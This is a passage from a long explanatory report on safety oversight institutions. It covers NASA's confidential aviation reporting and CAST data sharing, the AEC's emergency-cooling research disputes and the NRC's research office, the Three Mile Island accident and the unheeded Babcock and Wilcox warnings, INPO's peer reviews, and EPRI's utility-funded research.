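Some of the reports described crews distracted by chores and conversation at busy moments. In 1981 the FAA introduced the "sterile cockpit" rule, which bans non-essential activity during critical parts of a flight, such as take-off and landing. NASA gives the reporting system considerable credit for the rule. It also describes the system as key to the development, around 1979, of crew resource management, which trains pilots to divide the work, check one another and speak up when the captain is wrong. Manufacturers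 had no obvious reason to develop this training, because it was a way of working rather than a part they could sell.

These are NASA's own judgments, from a newsletter issue celebrating the system's fiftieth anniversary. In the same issue, NASA acknowledges that nobody can know how many accidents the reports prevented. The reports also cannot show how common a hazard is, because people choose whether to send them. They are a better source on flying than on aircraft design. Of the 36 alerts NASA sent in February 2026, only five concerned aircraft or their equipment, while 13 concerned airports.

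The FAA has since persuaded airline staff to report to programmes it takes part in by promising not to punish honest mistakes. FAA's *Out Front on Airline Safety* (2018) describes a crew that landed on a taxiway in 2017 and reported it through one of these programmes. A flooded electrical box had put out the runway lights, and the outage could have misled other crews too. A neutral body may therefore be less necessary once people believe the regulator's promise, though the FAA made its promise after NASA had spent two decades showing that confidential reporting could work.

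### Pooling flight data

In 1997 a White House commission and a congressional one both called for an 80 per cent cut in the aviation accident rate within ten years. According to Bozin's *Commercial Aviation Safety Team*, the airlines' association, Boeing and the largest pilots' union had already formed a joint safety group that January. The FAA and the industry set up the Commercial Aviation Safety Team (CAST) later the same year. Its members study which kinds of accident pose the greatest risk and agree on measures against them. Airlines adopt these measures voluntarily, although FAA inspectors may watch an airline more closely if it has not considered the risks that CAST identified.

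CAST first relied on accident records, but as crashes became rarer it needed evidence from ordinary flights. Airlines collect large amounts of this evidence from aircraft recorders and staff reports. A single airline may see a problem too rarely to recognise a pattern, but it has good reason not to show its pilots' mistakes to competitors or the regulator. Since about 2007 the Aviation Safety Information Analysis and Sharing programme has pooled this information. MITRE, a non-profit company that runs a research centre for the FAA, has held the airlines' data as a neutral third party. By 2018, 46 scheduled airlines and five manufacturers were taking part, and the data came from operators that accounted for 99 per cent of American airline operations.

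The pooled data helped to correct a fault in terrain warning systems, which alert pilots when they are flying too close to the ground. The Flight Safety Foundation (2009) wrote that no aircraft with a working system had ever flown into terrain under its pilots' control. But staff reports showed that the systems sometimes gave false alarms and that pilots were starting to discount the warnings. Analysts used the pooled data to find out what set off the false alarms. CAST then agreed on two changes, and reports of false alarms fell.

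### The 83 per cent

The FAA says that the risk of death in American commercial aviation fell by 83 per cent between 1998 and 2008. Reports of CAST's success often rely on this figure, but the FAA attributes the fall to CAST's work "along with new aircraft, regulations, and other activities".

The figure cannot be a comparison of deaths in 1998 and 2008, because the Bureau of Transportation Statistics' *U.S. Air Carrier Safety Data* lists one death in 1998 and three in 2008. Annual deaths vary too much for a comparison of two single years to be useful. They reached 531 in 2001, the year of the New York Airbus crash and the September 11 attacks, fell to zero in 2002 and were 52 in 2009, a year after the FAA's period ended.

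The Commercial Aviation Safety Team (CAST) measures risk in "full planeload equivalents". A crash that kills everyone on board counts as one and a crash that kills half counts as 0.5, whatever the size of the aircraft. CAST's *2000–2022 Fatality Risk Pareto* (2023) puts the total for those 23 years at 13.9, from 65 accidents. One crash with no survivors therefore adds as much as about 20 months of average risk, so the choice of years can still change the result considerably.

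Flying was also getting safer before CAST existed. *Steady Improvement* (Werfelman, 2024) reports a study that found that a passenger's risk of dying on a scheduled flight had fallen by about half every ten years for five decades. Worldwide, it fell from one in 1.3 million in 1988–1997 to one in 2.7 million in 1998–2007. If American risk had only halved, 50 per cent of it would have remained in 2008, whereas the FAA's figure implies 17 per cent. This suggests that the United States did better than the general trend, but the comparison is rough because the two figures use different measures and cover different countries. It also cannot separate the effect of CAST from that of the new aircraft and rules, since all of these affected nearly all American airlines at the same time. The evidence for particular measures is better. False terrain alarms fell after a change aimed at that problem, although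 avoiding a false alarm is only indirectly related to preventing a death.

Shared data also did not prevent the worst American airline accident in more than two decades. On 29 January 2025 an Army helicopter hit an American Airlines regional jet that was about to land in Washington, killing all 67 people aboard both aircraft. Investigators found that helicopters and airliners had come too close near the airport thousands of times before, according to Bloomberg's *‘Systemic’ Flaws Led to Fatal 2025 Midair Crash Near Washington* (2026). NTSB's *Systemic Failures Led to Midair Collision Over Potomac River in Washington* criticises the FAA for not analysing this data properly or acting on warnings from its own local controllers. The Army had no programme for monitoring flight data from its helicopters near major airports and took little part in safety reporting.

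The NTSB listed the FAA's placement of the helicopter route first in its statement of probable cause, and addressed 33 of its 50 recommendations to the agency. An investigator inside the FAA's own department would have found it harder to publish such criticism. The board still has to wait for the FAA to act on the recommendations.

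## Emergency cooling tests: why the US nuclear regulator has its own research

In 1974, Congress took the NTSB out of the Department of Transportation and broke up the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), which both promoted and regulated nuclear power. A dispute over emergency cooling had helped to discredit this dual role. Government scientists had found signs that the cooling might fail in an accident, and the AEC had tried to keep their results quiet.

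### Cooling a reactor that has lost its water

In an ordinary American reactor, water flows past thousands of metal-clad fuel rods and carries away their heat. If a large pipe broke, the water would turn to steam and rush out. The nuclear reaction would stop, because it needs the water, but the radioactive material in the rods would go on producing enough heat to melt the fuel. The emergency core cooling system is designed to pump in fresh water before the fuel melts.

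Emergency cooling has to work quickly because the zirconium alloy cladding on the fuel rods reacts with steam when it gets very hot. The reaction gives off hydrogen and more heat, and it makes the metal brittle. If the rods shattered, water could no longer flow between them, so the core might melt even with every pump running. The American Nuclear Society's *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study* cites a 1957 estimate that a sudden loss of coolant could cause 3,400 deaths and $7 billion in property damage if the emergency cooling and the containment building both failed.

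Engineers had long relied on the containment building to hold in the radioactivity whatever happened to the core. In the 1960s General Electric and Westinghouse began selling much bigger reactors without enlarging the containment to match. According to the NRC's history *Containing the Atom*, the AEC's outside Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards drafted a strongly worded letter about this in 1966. The commissioners asked the committee not to send it, fearing it would alarm the public, and the committee agreed to wait while a task force studied the problem.

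The task force reported in October 1967 that containment might not survive a meltdown, which left emergency cooling as the main protection. It also said that "sufficient reliance" could be placed on existing cooling systems. Six of the task force's members came from industry. Its chairman, William Ergen of Oak Ridge National Laboratory, had privately warned that the report might be too optimistic. He and a minority of members thought many of the conclusions were judgments unsupported by solid facts.

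The facts were scarce because nobody could break the main pipe of a working power station to see what happened. Vendors used computer models to calculate how their systems would perform, and the AEC's regulatory staff had few measurements to check the models against. Small laboratory experiments supplied some, but these were not always independent. Leyse (2018), in *NRC Cherry-Picking in the Post-Fukushima Era*, points out that the AEC paid Westinghouse and General Electric to test their own emergency cooling.

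### Regulators without a research budget

The AEC planned to fill the gap with LOFT, the Loss-of-Fluid Test, a small reactor in the Idaho desert that engineers would deliberately deprive of coolant. *The Shaw Effect*, a chapter of Idaho National Laboratory's own history, says LOFT's builders expected to run the main test in the winter of 1968.

They missed that date by a decade. The AEC changed the purpose of the project in 1967, from watching an unchecked meltdown to testing emergency cooling, so the reactor needed a new design. Milton Shaw, who ran the AEC's reactor development division, then insisted on strict quality standards, although the reactor was meant to undergo an accident. Construction stopped from May 1968 to October 1970. Shaw blamed the contractor, Phillips Petroleum, for poor management, and Idaho scientists blamed Shaw. Both complaints have some support in the record.

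Money was also short, and Shaw's division, which decided how to spend it, gave priority to the breeder, a reactor that makes more fuel than it uses. AEC spending on research into the ordinary reactors that utilities were buying fell from more than $30 million a year in the mid-1960s to about $23 million a year between 1968 and 1971. The regulatory staff needed the results to judge licence applications but had no research budget, and could not always find out what a project cost or when it would finish.

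Reactor vendors declined to fill the gap. They argued that their designs already had ample safety margins, that the AEC was studying accidents that would almost never happen, and that LOFT would produce results too late and on too small a scale to help. They were right that the results would come late. But an official who met them also noted their view that the AEC should pay for the answers, since it and its advisers had raised the questions. The government's budget office asked the AEC why it needed more safety research when it was already licensing reactors as safe.

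### The water that missed the core

In November and December 1970, Idaho researchers ran four tests on Semiscale, a small model of a reactor's cooling system. Its electrically heated core was nine inches long, compared with 144 inches in a power reactor. The researchers let the cooling water escape through a break and then injected emergency water. Steam pressure blocked the emergency water, and about 90 per cent of it flowed out through the break without reaching the core.

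The result did not show that a real system would fail, because Semiscale had a single cooling loop, while power reactors had two to four, so the emergency water had fewer ways around the blockage. It worried the regulators because the computer models had not predicted it, and the regulators' confidence in real plants rested on the same kind of calculation.

Oak Ridge's experiments on cladding were more directly damaging to the vendors. Industry tests had suggested overheated rods would swell by no more than 60 per cent, but Oak Ridge found they might swell by over 100 per cent and block the flow of water. Vendors claimed the cladding would hold as long as the core stayed below 2,700°F. In Oak Ridge's tests, the cladding became significantly brittle after two minutes at 2,500°F, or 35 minutes at 1,950°F.

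The AEC withheld the Semiscale results from the public and from the congressional committee that oversaw the agency, until two of the committee's members heard about them on a visit to Idaho. The Washington Post then put the story on its front page in May 1971. Meanwhile, the research was running out of money. Researchers had dismantled the Semiscale model to build a better one and could not afford to put it back together, and eight of the twelve people working on support for LOFT expected to lose their jobs.

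The Idaho scientists did the work and held the data independently of the vendors, but the AEC controlled their budget and the release of their findings. The AEC had its own reasons to fear bad news. More than fifty licence applications were waiting, some regions were short of electricity, and the AEC was seeking President Nixon's support for the breeder reactor.

### Interim rules and a long hearing

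In June 1971 the AEC issued interim criteria for emergency cooling without waiting for its own experts to finish their review. In a loss-of-coolant accident, the fuel cladding was not allowed to exceed 2,300°F, and no more than 1 per cent of it could react with water or steam. Vendors also had to assume that any emergency water injected while the reactor was still emptying would be lost, as the Semiscale tests had suggested. Some plants had to cut their power by 2 to 8 per cent.

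The vendors did not find the rules unreasonable, but some scientists in the AEC's laboratories doubted them. William Cottrell, who directed nuclear safety research at Oak Ridge, told the AEC that his staff doubted whether the 2,300°F limit would always prevent brittle cladding. The Union of Concerned Scientists called the criteria "operationally vague and meaningless" and wanted no new operating licences until the question was settled. In December 1971 the board considering a licence for the second Indian Point reactor, north of New York City, said it didn't have enough information to grant one.

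To avoid repeating the same dispute over every plant, the AEC held a national hearing on the criteria, which ran, with breaks, from January 1972 to July 1973. One of the main critics was Daniel Ford of the Union of Concerned Scientists, whom *Challenging the Atomic Energy Commission* describes as an economics graduate still in his twenties. His arguments carried weight because government scientists at the hearing shared some of his doubts. Every experiment, including Semiscale, was much smaller than a real reactor, so the AEC could not dismiss Semiscale's bad result because of its scale while relying on the good results.

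Some Idaho scientists would meet a reporter from *Science* only at night, on a back street in Idaho Falls. Press reports alleged that the AEC had harassed employees who argued for strict standards and had stopped research that cast doubt on emergency cooling. The NRC's *No Undue Risk* leaves open whether the AEC meddled with the research, but acknowledges that safety had to compete for money with more popular development programmes.

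The final criteria, in December 1973, lowered the limit to 2,200°F. They were strict enough that some vendors made significant changes to their fuel, and one utility closed an old plant instead of upgrading it. The AEC always said its critics had exaggerated the danger, and they may have. The Semiscale tests were a poor imitation of a power reactor, and other experiments had matched predictions. The NRC's shorter history of the period nonetheless faults the AEC for acting hastily to protect public confidence when it should have admitted the problem and taken time to study it.

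### LOFT and the models

The 1974 law moved reactor development to a new agency that later became part of the Department of Energy, and gave the NRC its research office. Regulators no longer had to ask the people developing reactors for test results. The office had $52 million in its first year, most of it for studying accidents and the flow of water and heat. About 40 per cent of it went to Idaho, and LOFT was the biggest single expense of the office's first decade.

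LOFT ran its first loss-of-coolant test with a nuclear core in December 1978. According to Idaho National Laboratory, the computer model had predicted that the fuel might reach 1,350°F and that cooling water would return within 90 seconds. The fuel reached about 1,000°F, and the water returned in 44 seconds.

Time reported that the physicist Henry Kendall of the Union of Concerned Scientists called the test meaningless, since LOFT had less than 2 per cent of the output of a typical plant. His colleague Robert Pollard compared it to using a kite to prove that a moon rocket would work. A LOFT scientist replied that nobody crashes a 747 into a building to test its safety. Kendall's objection carries less weight because LOFT's main purpose was to check the computer models, which did not need a full-sized reactor, although trusting a model at fifty times the size is still a leap. Later experiments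 varied the conditions, and the programme ended in 1985 with one that severely damaged the fuel.

The NRC also built its own computer models, in two versions. It used one, based on the cautious assumptions in the 1973 rules, for licensing decisions. The other, called "best estimate", was meant to describe what would really happen. Researchers compared the two and found that the rules were very cautious. For example, the rules required vendors to assume that the fuel gave off more heat after shutdown than it really would, and some other assumptions were physically unrealistic.

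In 1988 the NRC changed the rule to let a company use a realistic model if it estimates the model's uncertainty and shows a high probability that the reactor will stay within the limits. A company may still use the old assumptions instead. The NRC collected the supporting evidence in its *Compendium of ECCS (Emergency Core Cooling Systems) research*.

Independent research first found that the vendors' models were too optimistic about cladding and unproven on whether the water would reach the core. It later found that the models required by the 1973 rules were over-cautious. Those were different models, so the later finding does not show that the vendors' 1970 claims were right. The LOFT tests also cannot show how the plants of 1970 would have fared, because by the time they were run the AEC had tightened the limits and vendors had changed their fuel.

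The research also helped the industry. Overly cautious rules can force a plant to run at less than full power, and vendors had been saying for years that the AEC was too cautious. After the hearings, their word would hardly have been enough to justify relaxing the rules, but the regulator could rely on its own measurements to do so.

### Who proves and who checks

Since then, a company that wants a licence has had to demonstrate that its reactor is safe. The NRC checks the company's case with its own models and uses confirmatory research to test assumptions it doubts. It therefore doesn't have to match the vendors in everything, only to know enough to find the weak points.

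A separate test facility also helps in an emergency. When a reactor at Three Mile Island overheated in 1979, Idaho scientists altered Semiscale's pipes within 24 hours to resemble the plant's, and their results helped calm fears of a hydrogen explosion.

Much of the expertise the NRC buys belongs to organisations that may also work for the industry. Under a 1978 amendment to the Atomic Energy Act, anyone seeking a research or consulting contract must disclose interests that could bias the work. The NRC may normally sign only if it finds a conflict unlikely or can avoid it through the terms of the contract. Otherwise, it can sign only if this is in the national interest, and it must limit the effect of the conflict. Because the NRC screens each contract separately, the process does little about wider ties, such as the national laboratories' dependence on the Department of Energy.

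France used to have one body that did research and assessed reactors, the Institute for Radiological Protection and Nuclear Safety (IRSN), and another that made the decisions, the Nuclear Safety Authority (ASN). Outsiders could read IRSN's published opinions and see where ASN had departed from them. On 1 January 2025 the two merged into the ASNR. The government argued that a single body would work faster as France prepared to build new reactors. Many IRSN staff opposed the merger, and critics feared that decisions would influence the expert advice.

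The American case gives reasons both for and against separating safety research from the regulator. An institute with the right to publish would have made the Semiscale results much harder to suppress. But the AEC's regulators waited years for LOFT partly because the researchers answered to somebody else, which is a reason to put research inside the regulator. Separation also achieves little if the experts can be talked out of publishing, as the AEC's advisory committee was in 1966.

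### The NRC since May 2025

In May 2025 President Trump signed Executive Order 14300, which requires the NRC to revise its rules and, according to Power Magazine, to meet fixed licensing deadlines. According to Nuclear News' *Navy’s first terrestrial reactor coming to Indiana’s NWS Crane*, the NRC has 18 months to overhaul the rules, a period that ends in November 2026. The order also told the NRC to cut its Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, which first warned about core melting, to the minimum the law allows.

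The NRC then began what Morgan Lewis' *NRC Reorganization Aligns Staff to Changes in Commission’s Strategic Direction* (2026) calls its most significant reorganisation since 1987. The plan in the NRC's *Changes Ahead* organises the agency's work around new reactors, operating reactors, and nuclear materials and waste. The NRC keeps its research office, which takes over technical training. In a press release, the NRC (2026) describes itself as "built for speed without sacrificing safety".

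Whether it can do both depends considerably on its staff. Nuclear News' *NRC reviews first 100 days after reorganization* reports that the Government Accountability Office found a net loss of roughly 500 NRC employees between July 2024 and June 2026, and mentions competition from the nuclear industry for recruits. That total covers the whole agency, so it does not show how many researchers left.

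Only Congress can abolish the research office, because a statute created it. The statute does not protect its budget, which Congress cut sharply in the early 1980s. The office may also need new experiments, because LOFT and Semiscale tested water cooling and some of the reactors that companies now want to build would be cooled by gas, molten salt or liquid sodium.

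## Three Mile Island: a warning that stayed inside the manufacturer

The NRC's early research on emergency cooling concentrated on the sudden break of a large pipe. The worst accident at an American nuclear power station began instead with a small leak through a valve, on 28 March 1979 at the second reactor at Three Mile Island, near Harrisburg, Pennsylvania. The emergency pumps worked until the operators turned them down. More than a year earlier, two engineers at the reactor's vendor, Babcock and Wilcox (B&W), had worked out how such a leak could mislead operators and had asked the company to warn its customers.

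### How a small leak melted the core

In this kind of reactor, water under high pressure carries heat from the core to steam generators, where it boils a separate supply of water to drive the turbine. A tank called the pressurizer, which holds both water and steam, keeps the pressure high enough to stop the reactor's own water from boiling. If the pressure rises too far, a relief valve on top of the tank opens.

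President Carter appointed a commission led by John Kemeny, a mathematician and the president of Dartmouth College, to investigate the accident. Three Mile Island Alert's *The Nuclear Accident at Three Mile Island* reprints the commission's account, which begins 36 seconds after 4 a.m., with the reactor at 97 per cent power. The pumps that fed water to the steam generators stopped. The reactor's water heated up and expanded, the relief valve opened as intended, and a few seconds later the reactor shut itself down.

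The valve should then have closed, but it stuck open, and water and steam drained out through it. A light in the control room went off when the electric signal holding the valve open stopped, whether or not the valve had moved. The operators took the unlit light to mean that the valve was shut.

About two minutes into the accident, the emergency pumps started automatically and added roughly 1,000 gallons of water a minute. The operators had no instrument that measured how much water covered the core, so they judged it from the water level in the pressurizer. That level was rising even though the reactor was losing water. The pressure had fallen so far that water elsewhere in the system was starting to boil, and the steam pushed water up into the pressurizer and out through the open valve.

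The operators' training made things worse. They had learned never to let the pressurizer fill completely ("going solid"), because without a cushion of steam a small change in temperature can cause a damaging jump in pressure. B&W's training simulator could not reproduce a rising water level with falling pressure. So within five minutes of the first fault, the operators shut off one emergency pump and cut the flow from the other to a trickle.

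Water escaped through the open relief valve for two hours and 22 minutes, until the staff closed a backup valve. By then more than a third of the cooling water was gone, and the top of the core was dry. The zirconium cladding overheated and reacted with steam, as scientists had warned in the hearings of the early 1970s. About half of the core melted, although nobody knew this until engineers could look inside the reactor in the 1980s. The containment building held in nearly all the radioactivity. The commission expected too few extra cancers to detect and judged that the main harm to health was mental stress. It also concluded that the accident would have been insignificant if the operators had left the emergency pumps running.

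### The same valve, 18 months earlier

On 24 September 1977, a relief valve stuck open at Davis-Besse, another B&W plant, in Ohio. As at Three Mile Island, the water level in the pressurizer rose while the pressure fell, and the operators turned off the emergency pumps.

| | Davis-Besse, 1977 | Three Mile Island, 1979 |
|---|---|---|
| Reactor power at the start | 9% | 97% |
| Relief valve open for | About 20 minutes | 2 hours 22 minutes |
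| Emergency pumps | Operators turned them off | Operators cut them to a trickle |
| Fuel damage | None | About half the core melted |

The Davis-Besse reactor had been running at low power, so it gave off much less heat after it shut down, and the crew had more time to find the open valve. One of the crew later defended the Three Mile Island operators in *TMI Operators Took Actions They Were Trained to Take*, published on the pro-nuclear blog Atomic Insights. He writes that his own crew had stopped the pumps because "we were told to do it that way". He has a personal interest in this explanation, but a B&W memo of November 1977 supports it.

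### Kelly, Dunn and an unanswered question

Joseph Kelly, one of the B&W engineers who looked into the Davis-Besse event, worried that other crews would make the same mistake. On 1 November 1977 he wrote to several managers, proposing that B&W tell its customers not to stop emergency injection until temperature and pressure showed that the reactor was under control. The only written reply came nine days later from Frank Walters, who worked in the department that dealt with customers. Walters thought the Davis-Besse operators had responded correctly, given their training, and was concerned that following Kelly's advice could fill the pressurizer.

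Bert Dunn, who managed B&W's analysis of emergency cooling, then took up the case. In a memo of 9 February 1978, he wrote that if the same thing had happened at full power, it was "quite possible, perhaps probable" that the core would have been uncovered. He wanted operators to keep the pumps on until the water was at least 50°F below its boiling point, a direct check that it was not turning to steam. A week later, after talking to the customer department, he sent a revised version and thought the two sides had agreed.

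They had not. The customer department was still worried about going solid, and in August 1978 one of its managers, Donald Hallman, asked another engineering group to settle the question. That group's manager, Bruce Karrasch, told the commission he had treated the request as routine and passed it to a subordinate. Hallman never received a written answer, and B&W sent the instructions to its customers only after Three Mile Island.

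Nobody at B&W seems to have decided to hide the danger. The customer department had a technical objection, since a full pressurizer can cause damage, and the company had no procedure for resolving it by a set date. This makes the case more worrying in one respect, because a rule against concealment would have done little about an unanswered memo. The commission also found that relief valves had stuck open nine times at B&W plants before Three Mile Island, and that B&W had not told its customers about these failures.

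### Outsiders who also knew

Carlyle Michelson, an engineer at the Tennessee Valley Authority (TVA), found much the same problem by calculation. TVA, a federally owned power company, had ordered reactors from B&W, and Michelson was studying how they would behave with a very small leak. He concluded that the pressurizer level could mislead operators into stopping the emergency pumps. In 1978 TVA sent his analysis to B&W, which did not reply until early 1979 and did not warn its customers. Michelson's work also reached the NRC and its Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, but neither alerted the utilities.

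The NRC had learned of the Davis-Besse event directly and investigated it. In January 1978 an NRC official pointed out that operators might wrongly stop the pumps, but the warning stayed inside the agency. James Creswell, an NRC inspector, pressed his superiors about Davis-Besse for months before he got a meeting with two of the five commissioners on 22 March 1979, six days before the accident.

By early 1978 the vendor, the regulator and a customer had each worked out the essential point, but none of them had told the operators at Three Mile Island. The case supports the argument that a manufacturer's engineers understand its product best, because Kelly and Dunn recognized the problem early and proposed a specific, correct remedy. But their knowledge was not tacit, since Dunn's rule fits in a sentence and any operator could have followed it. Michelson's analysis also shows that a competent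 outsider with enough information about the design could find the problem.

A 1974 act required suppliers such as B&W to tell the NRC about defects that could create a substantial safety hazard. But in practice the supplier first had to recognise that it had such a defect, and B&W's managers were treating this one as an open question about operating advice. In 1980, after the accident, the NRC proposed to fine the company $100,000 for failing to report what it knew, a small sum compared with the cost of the accident.

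Making B&W send every such memo to the NRC would not have been enough either, because the NRC already had the information. The commission criticised the agency for concentrating on licensing new plants and having no systematic way to learn from those already running. The NRC responded by creating an office to analyse operating data and appointed Michelson its first director. It abolished the office in 1999 and gave its work to other parts of the agency.

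### An inspectorate that the industry owns

In its October 1979 report, the commission criticised almost everyone involved, including the operators, the utility, B&W and the NRC. It also told the nuclear industry to set and police its own standards of excellence. The utilities set up a joint centre for analysing accidents and, that December, the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) in Atlanta.

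INPO collects reports of equipment failures and mistakes from its members and circulates the lessons. If a valve stuck open in Ohio today, operators in Pennsylvania should hear about it without waiting for the vendor. INPO also sends teams that include experienced staff from other utilities to review each plant, write a confidential report for the utility and grade the plant. An undated description of INPO on the NRC's website calls this self-regulation through peer review. It describes an unusual arrangement in which the utilities oversee INPO but have given it the authority to press any of them to change.

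Most of that pressure falls on chief executives. They meet several times a year and must attend the meeting that discusses the plant evaluations, according to Claims Journal's *Nuclear Safety Model May Prove Useful for Oil Industry* (2010). The few dozen people whose opinion a utility boss is most likely to care about therefore learn of any poor grade. Michael Morris, whose company ran one nuclear station and dozens of other power plants, said he always knew what was happening at the nuclear station and knew less about two of his coal-fired units.

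Utilities face financial pressure as well as embarrassment. Under the Price-Anderson Act, if an accident at one plant costs more than that plant's own insurance covers, every reactor owner in the country must contribute to the bill. Devanney, a newsletter writer who much prefers INPO to the NRC, argues that utilities grasped only after Three Mile Island that they were insuring one another. He adds that a plant outside INPO would find it nearly impossible to get insurance. *A critical moment for the nuclear safety policeman* (Camacho, 2026) partly supports this, reporting that insurers consult INPO's standards when they decide whether to cover a reactor and at what price.

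Peer pressure can still fail for years. INPO repeatedly criticised the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania during the 1980s, but its owner changed little. In 1987 the NRC ordered the plant shut down after learning that control-room operators had been sleeping on duty. INPO's president then wrote a scathing letter to the company, and its two top executives soon left. INPO probably had more influence once the regulator had closed the plant.

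### What the public cannot read

INPO does not publish its plant reviews. In 1992 a federal appeals court in Washington ruled that the NRC could withhold INPO documents that the industry had given it voluntarily. The argument for secrecy is that staff will describe their mistakes more frankly if the reviews aren't published. NASA's reporting system for pilots also needs frank reports, but it removes the names and publishes the hazards. INPO keeps the hazards from the public too, perhaps because a report on a power station is hard to make anonymous.

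Critical Mass, an anti-nuclear project founded by Ralph Nader, obtained some of INPO's confidential reports for 1992 and 1993. They described rusted, poorly maintained components and unrealistic emergency exercises. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Study Faults NRC on Problems at Nuclear Plants*, the project calculated that the NRC's public reports had mentioned fewer than half of the shortcomings, although NRC inspectors could see INPO's findings. *Public citizen slams NRC on nuclear inspections*, an article in the trade newsletter Energy Daily, describes a comparison of 56 INPO reports with the NRC's assessments of the same plants. The comparison found issues in all eight of INPO's categories that the NRC had not addressed.

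The comparison is a little unfair, because INPO measures plants against excellence and the NRC measures them against legal requirements, so a plant with a long INPO list may not have broken any rule. But readers of the NRC's reports could not tell whether INPO's complaints involved broken rules, or see which ones the agency had considered and dismissed.

Members of Congress were worried enough about the NRC's reliance on INPO to ask the Government Accountability Office (GAO), Congress's auditor, whether the agency was using INPO's evaluations in place of its own oversight and INPO's warnings to plants in place of its own notices (GAO, *Nuclear Regulation*, 1991). Replacing the notices would matter to outsiders because the NRC publishes them.

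### Has it worked?

The United States has not had another accident on the scale of Three Mile Island, and INPO's supporters often cite this. The country came close in 2002, again at Davis-Besse, where acid in the cooling water had eaten through the thick steel of the reactor's lid and left only a thin inner lining to hold the pressure. Neither INPO's reviews nor the NRC's inspections had caught the corrosion.

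Camacho cites a 1998 MIT study that modelled INPO's effects and credited it with fewer unexpected shutdowns and more time at full output. This is plausible, but every American nuclear utility joined INPO, which left no similar plants for comparison, and the NRC tightened its own rules in the same years. The study also concerned reliability more than the risk of a rare accident.

After the Deepwater Horizon oil spill in 2010, the co-chairman of the White House commission on offshore drilling said the commission might recommend a body like INPO for oil companies. Claims Journal reports that he wanted this in addition to strong federal regulation.

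The NRC now relies on INPO for part of its work. Scott Morris, a former NRC official, told Camacho that the agency has in effect delegated some authority over operator and maintenance training. The NRC's chairman, Ho Nieh, called INPO's reviews "way more intrusive than anything the NRC does". He has also defended plans for fewer NRC inspections by pointing to the industry's safety culture. With fewer NRC inspections, INPO would have to catch more problems by itself, and the public would learn less about them.

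INPO has its weakest ties with reactor vendors, the kind of company that failed to pass on the warning in 1978. Its main members are utilities, but vendors can join a separate supplier programme, which included 11 of them in April 2026. Of nine companies in a government pilot programme for new reactors, only one, Natura Resources, had joined. Some of the others plan to operate the reactors they design. Oklo said it hoped to join, while an adviser to Aalo Atomics said it was too early to commit before the NRC had settled how it would oversee very small reactors. INPO is also in talks with other developers, many of which have yet to build anything. Some may join when they need insurance.

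## The Electric Power Research Institute: research paid for by utilities

INPO does not claim to do research, but the utilities that founded it already shared a body that did, the Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI). Most of EPRI's members buy and run power stations but do not design them. The product's buyers therefore pay for EPRI's safety research, whereas drug companies and Boeing pay for tests of their own products.

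### The tax that utilities wanted to avoid

On 9 November 1965 a relay opened at Niagara Falls and overloaded other power lines. The failure spread across eight northeastern states and two Canadian provinces, cutting power to about 30 million people, some for as long as 13 hours. EPRI's website credits this blackout with triggering the institute's creation, but EPRI Journal's *EPRI's 20th Anniversary* (1993) gives a longer history. In 1963 the chairman of the Federal Power Commission had urged utilities to organise their own long-term research, and a few months before the blackout they formed a research council with almost no staff. Manufacturers such as General Electric and Westinghouse still did much of the engineering that utilities needed, while the Atomic Energy Commission paid for most of the long-term research, mainly on nuclear power.

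Congressional hearings after the blackout showed that nobody had overall responsibility for the technical performance of the country's connected power systems. In 1971 Senators Warren Magnuson and Ernest Hollings proposed a federal agency for electricity research, funded by a small tax on every kilowatt-hour.

Utilities were used to dealing with state regulators and did not want a federal research programme. Shearon Harris, who ran Carolina Power & Light, helped persuade the senators to wait a year. He promised Magnuson that he would endorse the federal agency if the industry had not set up an alternative by then. Even under this threat, few other utility chief executives saw the value of joint research at first. Robert Bell of Consolidated Edison, New York's utility, recalled that the prospect of a major laboratory was the carrot, "but the Magnuson bill was the stick".

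Harris also won the support of the state regulators' national association for a plan that would let utilities recover their dues through customers' bills. Customers would therefore have paid for the research under either scheme, but the utilities' version left the utilities in control of it.

The utilities incorporated EPRI in April 1972 and chose Chauncey Starr to run it. Starr was the dean of engineering at the University of California, Los Angeles, and had earlier headed the nuclear company Atomics International. In a letter to the search committee, he insisted on objective research and on involving people who worried about the environmental and social effects of electricity in the studies. He expected the letter to rule him out, because he thought the utilities wanted an organisation that would mainly test hardware. They hired him and promised him a free hand for five years.

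The institute grew quickly. EPRI (1981) counted 650 sponsors, representing about 70 per cent of the country's generating capacity, and put its support for 1982 at $270 million. EPRI's *Consolidated Financial Statements* show revenue of $510 million in 2025, which is considerably less in real terms because American consumer prices have more than tripled since 1982. The statements also report members in the United States and more than 38 other countries. Most members are still electric utilities, but some are now government agencies and regulators. EPRI spent $184 million on nuclear work in 2025, more than on any other programme.

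### Who decides, and who does the work

Executives from utilities and other power organisations fill most of the board. EPRI's *Board of Directors Roster* (2025) lists a chair from Nebraska Public Power District and vice chairs from Exelon and Southern Company. The board's executive committee can have up to eleven members and must include one external director.

Utility staff also sit on the committees that advise on research. In 1981 about 450 industry representatives reviewed the programme's details and priorities. When EPRI took over projects that utilities had been running, some utilities feared losing their authority. Lou Elsaesser, who managed the transfer, recalled that the committees made them "the brains to tell EPRI what needed to be done".

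EPRI's organisers recognised that industry committees might not understand the public's priorities, so they added an Advisory Council. In 1981 it had 25 members, including seven state regulators whom NARUC, the regulators' association, picked to speak for electricity customers. The council comments on whether the research serves the public interest, but EPRI's board appoints it and can ignore its advice. EPRI did not expect the council's members to agree or to settle disputes between utilities and their critics. State regulators still sit on the council, according to NARUC. The Department of Energy's *2023 EAC Member Biographies* (2024) shows that the council also has a seat for a state consumer advocate.

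Some of those involved wanted EPRI to have its own laboratories, as the telephone company AT&T did. Starr thought high-voltage equipment would make this far too expensive. EPRI's staff therefore plan the research and pay others to do most of the practical work, some of it at test centres that contractors run for the institute. According to the National Academies, companies received 79 per cent of EPRI's spending on nuclear contracts in 1985, and universities about 5 per cent. The NRC relied mainly on national laboratories, so the industry and its regulator mostly bought research from different people, which gave some protection against a shared mistake.

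### How members pay, and who may read the results

In the 1980s a utility's dues depended on how much power it produced. Members now have more choice over what they buy. EPRI's 2025 portfolio for East Kentucky Power Cooperative requires a three-year commitment and a minimum payment of $250,000 outside nuclear research, and offers individual programmes on subjects such as boilers and power plant piping.

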